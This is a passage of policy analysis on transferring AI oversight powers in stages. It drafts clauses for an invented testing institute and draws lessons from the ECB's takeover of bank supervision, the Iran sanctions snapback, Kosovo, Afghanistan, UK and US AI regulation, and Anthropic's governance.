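A vacancy matters less at a regulator whose staff and daily work continue. The invented institute might have to refuse a release in its first week of stage 3, and the company could challenge the refusal if the signer lacked the authority. The minister should therefore appoint the head and a deputy before the transfer, and the law should let the deputy sign if the head's post is empty.

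### Staff, records and access

Some of the minister's officials know why earlier cases ended as they did, but they may prefer to stay in the ministry or take a job with a developer. The invented law could offer them a move to the institute on the same pay and pension, and could send those who refuse there on loan for a few months. The files will also have gaps. For example, a company may have promised the minister by telephone to keep a feature switched off, and the institute can't enforce a promise it doesn't know about. Before the transfer, both bodies should sign a list of every case, promise, exemption and deadline, and each should keep a copy. The law must also allow the minister to hand over confidential documents, since companies may have supplied them for the minister's use only.

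The invented institute already has access to models from stage 2. But the minister may also rely on secret intelligence that the institute's staff aren't cleared to read, and clearance can take months. An oversight body with no role in an earlier stage would also need accounts on companies' systems and passes to secure facilities. The safest check is a rehearsal in which each person logs in, opens a real file and runs a test. The outgoing holder's accounts should stay open until this is done and then be closed, because thieves could use a forgotten account to get in.

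### Open investigations and notice to developers

Suppose a minister has suspended a model, and the power to suspend then passes to an institute. Unless the law provides otherwise, the company could argue that the order ended with the minister's power and put the model back on the market that day. The law should keep every order in force until the institute changes it, and treat each step the minister has taken in an open case as the institute's own. If the minister is within days of deciding a case, it may be sensible to let the minister finish, but with a deadline after which the case moves to the institute anyway.

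Developers need to know the date of the transfer, where to send their notices, and which rules apply to a release that they propose before the transfer and launch after it. Otherwise, a company could notify the ministry on the last day of stage 2 and claim that the institute had no right to look at the release. For the first few months, a notice to either body could count as a notice to both, and each would have to forward what it receives to the other within a day. If the date is announced early, a company that expects the institute to be stricter may hurry its release, so the minister has to keep using the old power until the last day.

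### How the European Central Bank took over bank supervision

A much larger transfer of this sort happened on 4 November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's biggest banks from national authorities. In the financial crisis, rescues of failing banks had pushed governments into debt, and indebted governments had weakened their banks in turn. European leaders agreed in 2012 to break this cycle with common supervision. The regulation that gave the ECB its powers dates from 15 October 2013, so the ECB had just over a year to prepare.

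The ECB spent part of the year hiring. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), it advertised 113 times and received 25,000 applications. By the end of 2014 it had filled about 85 percent of the 1,073 posts in its plan for 2015.

The ECB also examined the banks before taking responsibility for them. The examination covered 130 banks with assets of €22 trillion, over 80 percent of the euro area's banking system (ECB, 2014). An asset quality review checked whether loans and other assets were worth what the banks had reported for the end of 2013. A stress test estimated how much capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, the banks would lose in a severe downturn. The ECB (2014) published the results on 26 October, nine days before the transfer.

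| What the ECB found | Amount |
|---|---|
| Overvalued assets | €48 billion |
| Additional loans and other exposures in the non-performing category, where borrowers are unlikely to repay in full | €136 billion |
| Capital that the banks would lose in the severe scenario | €263 billion |
| Missing capital, at 25 banks | €25 billion |

Most of the overvaluation, €37 billion, did not leave any bank short of capital. The ECB added this to the €25 billion capital shortfall and put the overall impact at €62 billion. Twelve of the 25 banks had already closed their gaps by raising €15 billion during 2014, according to the National Bank of Slovakia's *Results of the comprehensive assessment*. Banks with a shortfall had two weeks to submit a plan and, as Proto Thema reported, up to nine months to find the money. Both deadlines fell after the transfer, so the ECB inherited open cases, but it already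 knew them from its own findings.

The examination also separated problems that predated the handover from those that arose after it. Without it, if a bank had collapsed in December 2014, the ECB and the national supervisor could have blamed each other for missing the warning signs. The invented institute could similarly use its stage 2 powers to test every listed company's current models and publish the results shortly before stage 3. It would still need its own blind tests, because the ECB's exercise examined the banks, not the ECB's ability to supervise them.

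The ECB works alongside the national supervisors rather than replacing them, so in effect the overlap period has no end. About 3,200 smaller banks stayed under direct national supervision, although the ECB can take over supervision of any of them when it considers this necessary. Each large banking group (there were 129 at the time of the audit) has a joint team of ECB and national staff. In March 2016 these teams had the equivalent of 846 full-time staff from the national authorities, about 65 percent of the total, and 455 from the ECB. The national staff worked from their own authorities' offices, and those authorities decided how many people to provide.

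This let the ECB draw on the national supervisors' knowledge without moving hundreds of people to Frankfurt. It also left the ECB formally responsible for work it did not fully control. The European Court of Auditors found that the ECB had too little say over the skills and composition of the teams. On-site inspection teams usually included very few ECB staff, and a supervisor from the bank's home or host country led most of them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ECB had gained formal authority, but the national supervisors kept much of the real authority.

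Evaluations of the changeover itself were fairly favourable. The auditors concluded that the new system started on schedule and that the recruits they sampled had the right skills. In a resolution recorded by Parltrack, the European Parliament called the system successful in both its operation and the quality of its supervision. The resolution passed by 351 votes to 112, with 30 abstentions.

The auditors were more critical of the planning. The ECB had estimated its staffing needs from what national authorities had used, without a detailed analysis of the more demanding new system, and there were signs that it was understaffed. A standard decision took about five weeks. A later audit, on how the ECB handles banks in crisis, found its resources satisfactory but found flaws in initial planning and in moving staff to the most urgent cases, according to Financial Institutions News (2018).

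The evidence that the ECB carried out the changeover competently is much better than the evidence that it supervised banks better than its predecessors had. The ECB refused to give the auditors many of the documents they requested, including inspection reports and the minutes of its Supervisory Board, saying that these were outside the auditors' mandate. It also had no formal public measure of how effective its supervision was.

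### A 90-day overlap for the invented institute

The trigger clause for the invented institute has stage 3 begin as soon as the certifier declares the conditions met, provided that month 24 has arrived. That can leave no time for a changeover. A drafter could instead have stage 3 begin 60 days after the declaration, still with month 24 as the earliest date, and add these rules:

> The overlap period lasts 90 days, 60 before stage 3 begins and 30 after. Until stage 3 begins, the minister decides every case, and before each decision the institute shall record under seal what it would have decided. When stage 3 begins, the minister's power to suspend releases ends, and all open cases and all orders in force pass to the institute. For the next 30 days, the minister's staff shall answer the institute's questions but may not decide cases.

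If the certifier approved the institute at month 30, stage 3 would begin at about month 32. Those two months would also give a court time to rule on an appeal before the transfer of power.

Only one body decides at any time, which is the main difference from giving both the power for 90 days. The sealed decisions let the two compare their judgement while the minister is still in charge. If they disagree on four cases out of ten, they can find out whether the institute has missed something or the minister has been too lenient. Sixty days may produce only a few real cases, so the institute should also decide some old ones, with the outcomes removed from the files.

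The law should set the day and hour of the transfer. Ten o'clock on a Tuesday morning is better than midnight on 1 January, because lawyers, engineers and company contacts will be at work if something goes wrong. If an emergency is under way, the institute could ask for a single postponement of up to 14 days. The minister should not have this right, because a minister who wanted to keep the power could usually find an emergency to justify a delay.

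An auditor who belongs to neither body could carry out the first review six months later. The review should look for cases that nobody handled, missed deadlines, lost staff and accounts that still work when they shouldn't. The auditor needs access to every file, including confidential ones, and the invented law should say so explicitly. The ECB and its auditors ended up in a dispute because they read the audit mandate differently.

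### Who can reverse a transfer, and what happens if nobody acts

The review may find that the transfer was a mistake. A step-back clause returns authority to an earlier stage under conditions already set by law. It is narrower than a failsafe, which can change or cancel the whole arrangement. Anthropic's shareholders hold a failsafe of this kind over its trust.

If the minister in the invented country could take the power back at will, the institute would have to consider the minister's reaction before every refusal. If only the institute could start a reversal, it would probably never do so. A safer arrangement is to let the minister or a group of legislators request a reversal and have the certifier decide whether the evidence supports it. The evidence should concern the institute's performance, such as failed blind tests, missed deadlines or a leak of companies' secrets. An unpopular decision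 should not count, because the institute received its power to make some unpopular decisions.

The clause also has to settle what happens if the legislature does nothing, as this table shows for the invented law.

| Rule | Result if the legislature never votes | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The power returns to the minister only if the legislature votes for this | The institute keeps the power | Supporters of the transfer |
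| The power returns 30 days after a valid request unless the legislature votes against this | The minister gets the power back | Opponents of the transfer |
| The power returns after a valid request, but only for 90 days unless the legislature renews the return | The minister holds the power for 90 days, then the institute gets it back | Opponents for 90 days, then supporters |

### The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

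The United Nations has used a rule that reverses an arrangement unless someone acts to keep it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted sanctions through Resolution 2231. Any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore them.

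Under the "snapback" procedure, a participant in the deal could start a 30-day period by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old sanctions returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within that time to continue the relief, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* (2026) explains. A veto could not prevent the sanctions from returning, because it could only block the resolution to continue the relief.

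France, Germany and the United Kingdom announced on 28 August 2025 that they were invoking the procedure, according to Anews' *US accuses Russia, China of blocking UN sanctions body to 'protect' Tehran* (2026). The Council did not adopt a resolution to keep the relief in place, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles, among other measures (Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026)).

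Russia, China and Iran deny that this reversal was valid, noting that the United States left the deal in 2018. Russia also argues that the three European countries lost the right to invoke the procedure through their own breaches. Iran says that Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions expired on 18 October 2025, according to the Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. The European countries and the United States answer that the sanctions had already returned three weeks earlier. In March 2026, despite Russian and Chinese objections, the Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to hold a meeting on the sanctions. The vote suggests that most members accept the reversal or at least want to discuss it, but it does not settle the legal question.

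The dispute has had practical effects because the sanctions came back with an oversight committee and a panel of expert monitors, both of which depend on decisions that Russia and China can obstruct. By September 2026 the committee still had no chair and could not work, and the two countries had rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, which was due to end nine days later (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). Britain's ambassador said the sanctions still bound every member state. A state that ignores them now has less reason to expect an independent report on its conduct.

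To avoid some of these problems, the clause should make the return of supporting bodies, including their leaders, staff and budgets, as automatic as the return of the power. It should also state whether a party that has broken the agreement can still invoke the clause, who decides if an invocation is valid, and whether a reversal that starts before the clause expires continues afterwards. An advantage of using a national law is that a court can settle disputes about its meaning.

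### What a step-back cannot return

A legal power can go back to the minister in a day, but restoring the minister's ability to use it may take longer. Suppose the minister in the invented country had six specialists on AI releases and all of them left within a year of the transfer. A reversal would then return the power to an office where nobody understood the cases. Keeping two or three of the specialists, with current clearances and a practice case every few months, would cost money but make the transfer much easier to reverse.

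Other effects are permanent. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy. If the institute wrongly allows this, returning its powers to the minister will not remove those copies. A wrong refusal is usually easier to correct, because the company can release the model later, although it may have lost customers. For the first year of stage 3, the law could therefore let the institute refuse any release on its own authority but require a second opinion before it allows a company to publish a highly capable model's weights.

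The certifier also doesn't have to be as sure if the transfer can be reversed. The threshold for stage 3 was 0.8 because a premature transfer would do four times as much harm as a late one. If a step-back clause would prevent half the harm of a premature transfer, the threshold falls to 2/3, or about 0.67. If the minister's specialists have left and the clause would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold falls only to 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78. The clause can't prevent harm that nobody notices in time.

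### A step-back clause for the invented institute

The standard for taking a power away should differ from the standard for granting it. The hypothetical institute had to find all 59 planted capabilities to gain its stage 3 powers. Even a good institute, with a true miss rate of 1 percent, would often fail that test, so one miss is weak evidence that an institute has become unfit. Four or more misses out of 59 are much stronger evidence, because a good institute would miss that many only about 0.3 percent of the time, while one with a miss rate of 10 percent would do so about 85 percent of the time.

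> (1) The minister, or one third of the legislature's members, may ask the certifier to return the stage 3 powers to the minister. (2) The certifier shall agree if the institute missed four or more of 59 planted capabilities in its latest blind tests or, within six months, failed to decide three cases on time. The certifier shall answer within 14 days. If it does not, the powers stay with the institute. (3) A return ends after 90 days unless the legislature votes to renew it for another 90 days. The same rule applies to each renewal. (4) During a return, the minister has the same powers over releases as the institute had. The institute keeps its stage 2 powers, its staff and its budget, and all orders remain in force. (5) This clause expires three years after stage 3 begins, unless the legislature renews it. A return that began before the clause expires may continue, and the legislature may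 still renew it.

The 90-day limit protects the institute from a minister who wants to make a temporary return permanent, because the minister must win a public vote every three months to keep the power. Meanwhile, the institute can repair its methods, since it can still compel tests and pay its evaluators. The certifier should weigh missed deadlines carefully as evidence, because a flood of applications or a cut in funding could cause them. It should also be able to disregard delays for which the minister is responsible.

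The weakness is that an institute that has not improved gets its powers back if the legislature fails to vote. Running new blind tests by day 75 and publishing the results would at least make it awkward for legislators to ignore the problem. If the minister is competent and does not want to keep the powers, a drafter could reverse the default, so that the minister keeps them until the institute passes. This would be a mistake if the minister fought the original transfer, because the minister would again gain from every delay.

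## Recognising a transfer that is late, premature or empty

A step-back clause is useful only if someone notices that a transfer has gone wrong. The transfer may never come, or it may come before the receiving body is ready. The body may get its powers but not use them. The regulated companies may rewrite the conditions, or authority may move without anyone declaring a transfer. A remedy for one of these failures can cause another. For example, a deadline that prevents a late transfer makes a premature one more likely.

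### Late: Britain's missing second stage

Transfers are often late because nobody is required to decide whether to make them. While a voluntary arrangement works, a law seems unnecessary, and after an accident ministers can announce a review instead of legislating. If nobody introduces a bill, companies that prefer the voluntary arrangement don't have to oppose one. The early signs of a late transfer are a plan without a date and a next step that depends on somebody finding it "necessary".

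A British white paper of March 2023 set out five principles for AI, including fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them without any new law. Regulators would issue guidance within 6 to 12 months. The government would legislate after the first 12 months if this proved necessary and parliamentary time permitted (Data Protection Report, 2023). It expected to add a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles (Walker Morris, 2023), and it consulted on this duty.

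The government could postpone this second stage indefinitely without breaking a commitment, because it had set no test for whether the stage was necessary and nobody had to announce a decision at month 12. Even if the stage had gone ahead, regulators would only have had to consider the principles. Developers would have had no new duties, and nobody would have gained the power to demand access to a model.

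More than three years later Parliament had passed neither the duty nor a general AI law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted in September 2026 that the AI bill expected since 2024 had still not appeared under the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a dedicated act and a statutory body that could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*.

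In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary", wording close to that of 2023. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She noted that the government would only "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to a cybersecurity bill and "look at" the reporting of near misses. At the end of November the Prime Minister announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (10 Downing Street), but neither gives AISI any powers.

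AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies' goodwill. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI resumed testing frontier models in October, after the United States had blocked access for testers from other countries. The interruption shows that AISI's access is fragile, but a British law might not have prevented it, because the companies would have faced contradictory orders from two governments.

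### Late: voluntary testing in the United States

The American first stage also dates from 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes some continuity between those commitments and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

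The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to release it. Until he does, outsiders can't tell whether it contains conditions for a second stage.

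On the day of the order, OpenAI published a plan for federal law that does have stages, starting with CAISI, the government's testing centre. Congress would make CAISI permanent and give it funds, faster hiring and access to classified computing. Once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and developers would have to publish the findings and their response. Independent assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically examine the largest developers, including their progress towards AI that improves itself.

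The order of the stages is sensible, but the blueprint doesn't define sufficient capacity, name a certifier or set a date. If Congress never paid for the first stage, the second would never begin. This is a real possibility, since the centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A better clause might require evaluations once CAISI had 60 evaluators with security clearance, or 18 months after the law took effect, whichever came first. (Both numbers are illustrative.)

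Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It sets up four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

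The accord's signatories accept that making the four layers compulsory by law could become a sensible next stage, according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord sets no deadline for considering this. The companies' commitments could still improve safety, but they do not start a transfer of authority to the government.

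Congress has begun to consider alternatives. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A bill of 10 November goes further, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access before release, and could generally release a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form AI legislation would take. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects interest from both parties but warns that divided government makes the timing uncertain.

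### The case for staying voluntary

Collyer Bristow explained that the 2023 white paper proposed no legislation because statutory restrictions might hinder and delay innovation. Ludlam and colleagues add practical objections. A law takes time to draft, so it can't deal with immediate risks. Developers update their systems constantly, which makes it hard to say what a regulator has approved. A single regulator for every sector might also lack specialist knowledge of, for example, healthcare. Legislating is also harder for Britain because American and Chinese firms make most of the leading models, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that these firms are outside British jurisdiction.

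Voluntary testing also started quickly and let AISI build its expertise before anyone could sue over its findings. These are good reasons to begin without a law, but weaker reasons to leave the next decision without a date, particularly after three years of evidence. A government that concludes voluntary testing is the better permanent arrangement can say so and defend the choice. The transfer is late when the government keeps promising a second stage but never decides on it.

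One remedy is to require the minister to introduce a bill by a fixed date or publish the reasons for not doing so. This is a small burden, but a minister could publish the same reasons every year. An automatic start is much harder to evade but may come too early.

### Late, then waived: Kosovo

Conditions can also delay a transfer for years until the people who set them abandon them. The United Nations took over the administration of Kosovo, then a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, in 1999 after a war and a NATO bombing campaign. The Security Council left Kosovo's final status open. From 2002 the UN mission's policy of "standards before status" required Kosovo's new institutions to govern well enough before talks on independence could start.

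In December 2003 the mission published eight standards:

- functioning democratic institutions
- the rule of law
- freedom of movement
- the return of refugees and the rights of minorities
- the economy
- property rights
- dialogue with Belgrade
- the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civilian emergency force made up largely of former fighters.

Many established states would struggle to meet a list this broad. Kosovo's government could not meet all of it alone, because Serbs who had fled could decide not to return and Belgrade, which opposed independence, could refuse to talk. Opponents of the transfer could therefore keep some of its conditions from being met, as could the minister who sets the invented institute's budget.

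In March 2004 riots in Kosovo killed 19 people and drove thousands, mostly Serbs, from their homes. The UN Secretary-General then asked Kai Eide, a Norwegian diplomat, to assess the situation and, in 2005, to review whether talks on Kosovo's status could begin. That October Eide reported that Kosovo had built new institutions and passed many laws, but that its courts were weak, organised crime and corruption were widespread, and few Serbs had returned. He recommended starting the talks anyway, arguing that there would never be a good moment and that Kosovo could not be allowed to stagnate again. The Security Council agreed that month, and Kosovo declared independence in February 2008.

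Eide's recommendation was defensible, because waiting was dangerous too and might not have produced better courts. But once the talks no longer depended on the standards, the UN had much less leverage to make Kosovo meet the remaining ones. Kosovo's leaders could also have guessed that the UN would not govern them forever, so the threat to withhold talks had probably been weakening for some time. An early sign that conditions will be waived is a review that focuses on the dangers of delay and includes little about which conditions the body has met.

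The drafter can reduce this risk by making only a few conditions essential and transferring some of the powers when the conditions are partly met. Anything left off the essential list is then less protected, and in Kosovo that might have included the rights of Serbs. A legislature that waives a condition can still set a deadline for meeting it. For example, if the invented institute entered stage 3 with too few evaluators, the law could give it a year to hire the rest.

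### Premature: Afghanistan

In November 2010 NATO and the Afghan government agreed that Afghan forces would take the lead for security throughout the country by the end of 2014. Responsibility passed in five groups of provinces and districts. Handovers began in July 2011, and President Karzai announced the last group in June 2013. Officially, the timing of each area's handover depended on conditions there. The end date stayed fixed, however, so a poor assessment could delay one province's handover for a while but not the whole transfer.

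A fixed transfer date puts upward pressure on ratings, because a low rating won't delay the transfer and will only embarrass the people responsible for preparing the receiving body. In June 2010 the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) reported that the coalition's system for rating Afghan units was unreliable and had sometimes overstated what they could do. The coalition was already replacing the system by then. In August 2011 it changed the name of the top rating from "independent" to "independent with advisors". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that this change was partly responsible for a later increase in the number of units with the top rating.

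The coalition changed systems again in 2013. In February 2014 SIGAR warned that the coalition would know less about Afghan units as its advisers left. Later that year the coalition classified the summary of its assessments, which SIGAR had been using to inform the public.

Suppose an institute has 40 evaluators, of whom 10 can assess a model alone and another 15 can do so with help from a developer's engineers. If the top grade changes from "independent" to "independent with support", the share with that grade rises from 25 percent to 62.5 percent, although nobody's skills have improved. To prevent this, the law can fix the grades in advance and require anyone who changes them to publish results on both scales for two years. Double reporting takes staff time and can keep a poor scale in use longer than necessary. It also doesn't make the institute ready, so the law may need to limit the powers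 transferred on the fixed date. The outgoing holder would then have to keep working on the remaining cases.

The effect of the transfer's timing on what followed is harder to judge. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, more than six years after the transition ended. In between, the United States made a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban and removed the troops and contractors that Afghan forces relied on. The loss of Kunduz in 2015 is more direct evidence, because Afghan forces needed American air support to retake the city.

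When postponing a transfer became too damaging, officials in Kosovo waived the criteria, and officials in Afghanistan changed what the top rating meant. An AI transfer could put officials under similar pressure. However, these cases can't show how often AI transfers will fail, because both were attempts to build a state after a war. An AI testing institute will not have to hold territory against an insurgency, recruit soldiers who may die or settle a border dispute. Its mistakes may also be easier to hide than the loss of a city.

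A readiness rating for an AI oversight body goes out of date sooner than the Afghan ratings did, because AI models change much faster than the Taliban's weapons did. The Taliban adapted, but a battalion that could hold a road in 2012 faced broadly similar weapons in 2014. The oversight body's rating therefore needs an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test.

### Empty: powers that nobody uses

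A body may receive a power but lack the staff, money, independence or confidence to use it. Early signs include a vacant top post, a budget that stays the same while the work grows, and a long run of approvals without conditions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust left some of its rights to appoint directors unused for a time.

In government, the closest example is the American testing centre CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although it has no binding powers that it could fail to use. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's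 staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics fear it could suppress unwelcome findings. The administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance with the September accord.

Time limits can also make a power empty. Under both OpenAI's blueprint and the November bill, a developer may release a model if the government misses its deadline. If a centre can finish four evaluations in 30 days and ten models arrive on the same day, six would miss the deadline. The bill allows a 30-day extension, but that would still leave two models unevaluated, even if no more arrived. Rival developers often release models close together, so this could happen without anyone planning it. One solution is to let the centre pause the deadline for the models it considers most dangerous, though this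 would delay some harmless releases.

An oversight body that has never refused a release may still have real power, because developers who expect a refusal may fix a model before they submit it. How much a run of approvals shows depends on its length. If one release in ten has a serious flaw when developers submit it, a competent body would approve ten in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), so ten approvals are weak evidence. It would approve 50 in a row only about 0.5 percent of the time. After 50 approvals, either the developers are fixing flaws beforehand or the body is missing them. An auditor can find out which by looking for models that developers changed or withdrew after the body asked questions.

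Protected funding and published reasons for every decision make an empty transfer less likely. However, protected funding gives the legislature less control over spending, and writing the reasons takes evaluators' time. Requiring a minimum number of refusals would be a mistake, because the body would then have to block some safe models.

### Rewritten: Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies that can amend a condition binding them have the strongest motive to do so just before it takes effect. Warning signs are a revision shortly before a major release, a change in wording from "will" to "aims to", and an amendment that no outsider had to approve.

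In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to model capabilities, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's dangers. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge and relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge did not transfer authority, but it was a condition the company had set for itself, and a company could likewise drop a transition condition from its charter.

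Anthropic gave several reasons. If careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. Anthropic's tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to act, and a single company could not implement the strongest security measures alone.

Critics replied that a pledge to pause has value only if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but the company had competitors in 2023 too, and people who relied on the pledge could reasonably assume that it had taken competition into account. Still, openly revising a pledge is better than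 keeping a published one that the company would not honour.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV. This is some evidence that Anthropic is still willing to pause after the revision. But the company now decides case by case, and outsiders have no stated condition against which to judge its decisions.

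The remedy is to require an outsider's consent for any amendment that weakens a condition, or at least six months' public notice before it takes effect. Bad rules would then stay in force for longer, and some companies would make fewer promises. Both drawbacks are acceptable for a condition that governs who holds power over AI. A faster procedure makes sense for a technical threshold that researchers may soon find to be wrong, provided an outside expert confirms the error.

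### Drift: who sets the standards

Authority can also move without a transition condition, a certifier or a date. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that this is happening with AI standards. A law requires an AI system to be accurate, fair and open to human oversight, but leaves the details to standards bodies, which are late. Meanwhile, the company that provides the system decides what "accurate" means and documents how it meets that definition. When a case reaches a court, that document may be the only detailed account of what the law requires, in which case the company has helped to set the standard for judging its own system.

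The EU standards bodies missed their deadline of August 2025. The article finds the same pattern in American employment law. Federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to show that a hiring test does not discriminate, but they were written for paper-and-pencil tests. Nobody has written an equivalent for machine learning, so companies that use AI in hiring devise their own. In Canada, critics noticed a gap in a 2022 bill before it became law. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" systems to later regulations, and it died in 2025 after companies, unions and academics objected that they could not judge rules that did not yet exist.

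The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for its last step. The article predicts that courts will refer back to companies' documents, but it cites no AI judgment in which a court did so. Its example of harm, the Dutch tax authority's wrongful accusation of about 26,000 families, shows what can happen without an outside benchmark for errors. But the tax authority is a public body, so the case does not show power moving to AI companies. The article also acknowledges that a company's standard may not survive review by a court or regulator.

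Publishing the standards may not end the drift, depending on who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that technology company experts dominate the European standards bodies and that civil society has little influence. *European standardization in flux*, a scholarly analysis, is more reassuring. It finds that the European Commission has a range of robust ways to influence how standards bodies work and what they produce. If so, the Commission can reverse some of the drift, provided it chooses to. In the United States, the September accord leaves standards and best practices to meetings of the companies.

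Authority can also drift towards a government. The Center for American Progress argues that the unpublished American framework, combined with the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, amounts to a licensing system. Congress never voted for such a system, and the executive order explicitly disclaims one.

Just Security's article offers a useful test for drift, which is whether a regulator can use the rule to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The article recommends that lawyers and engineers draft each provision together, and that research funders pay for concepts both groups can use, but accepts that neither step would be enough. A drafter could add a rough interim standard that applies until the official one is ready. The interim standard would contain mistakes, and some companies would pay to comply twice, but the regulator would have its own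 starting point. The invented institute, for example, could publish a format for safety cases in stage 1, before every company has developed its own.

### A diagnostic table

Each of these failures has a harmless situation that resembles it, so the table includes the evidence that would distinguish them.

| Failure | Early signs | Harmless explanation to rule out | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
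| Late | No date; officials "consider" and "explore"; the body's budget does not grow | The body is not ready, and published test results show steady progress | A long-stop date | The body may get powers too early |
| Premature | Ratings improve after a change of definition; assessments become secret | The new scale is better, and old results recalculated on it also show improvement | Fixed grades that expire; fewer powers on the fixed date | Double reporting; the outgoing holder has to stay involved |
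| Empty | Vacant posts; no published work; approvals without conditions | Developers fix models beforehand, and the files show the changes | Protected funding; published reasons; a clock that the body can stop | Less control over spending; some safe releases wait |
| Rewritten | Weaker wording just before a condition would take effect | The old condition had an error that an outside expert confirms | Outside consent or a notice period | Bad rules last longer; companies promise less |
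| Drift | Regulators cite companies' documents because they have no standard of their own | The regulator compared several methods and openly adopted one | Interim public standards | Early mistakes; some companies comply twice |

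## Passing board control inside an AI company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been transferring control of its board in stages since 2023. Control is passing from its stockholders, who would elect every director in an ordinary company, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the business. In 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic added a second arrangement, which gives its founders a majority of the general votes until most of them have left. Neither transfer requires the recipients to pass a test.

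### What the Trust can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' returns. Its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But the law only permits directors to consider the public. Anthropic explained when it announced the Trust in 2023 that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so others have little power over a director who always puts returns first.

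The Trust is meant to correct this by giving some of the votes for directors to people who gain nothing from a higher share price. After a funding round in 2023, the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock has no claim on profits, but it lets the Trust elect and remove a growing number of directors. The company must also notify the Trust before taking certain actions that could significantly alter the business.

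The power to choose directors is far-reaching but slow. A trustee who thinks next week's release is dangerous can't stop it. The Trust would have to persuade or replace the directors it elected, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. Anthropic expects the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrate on long-term ones, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders have reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

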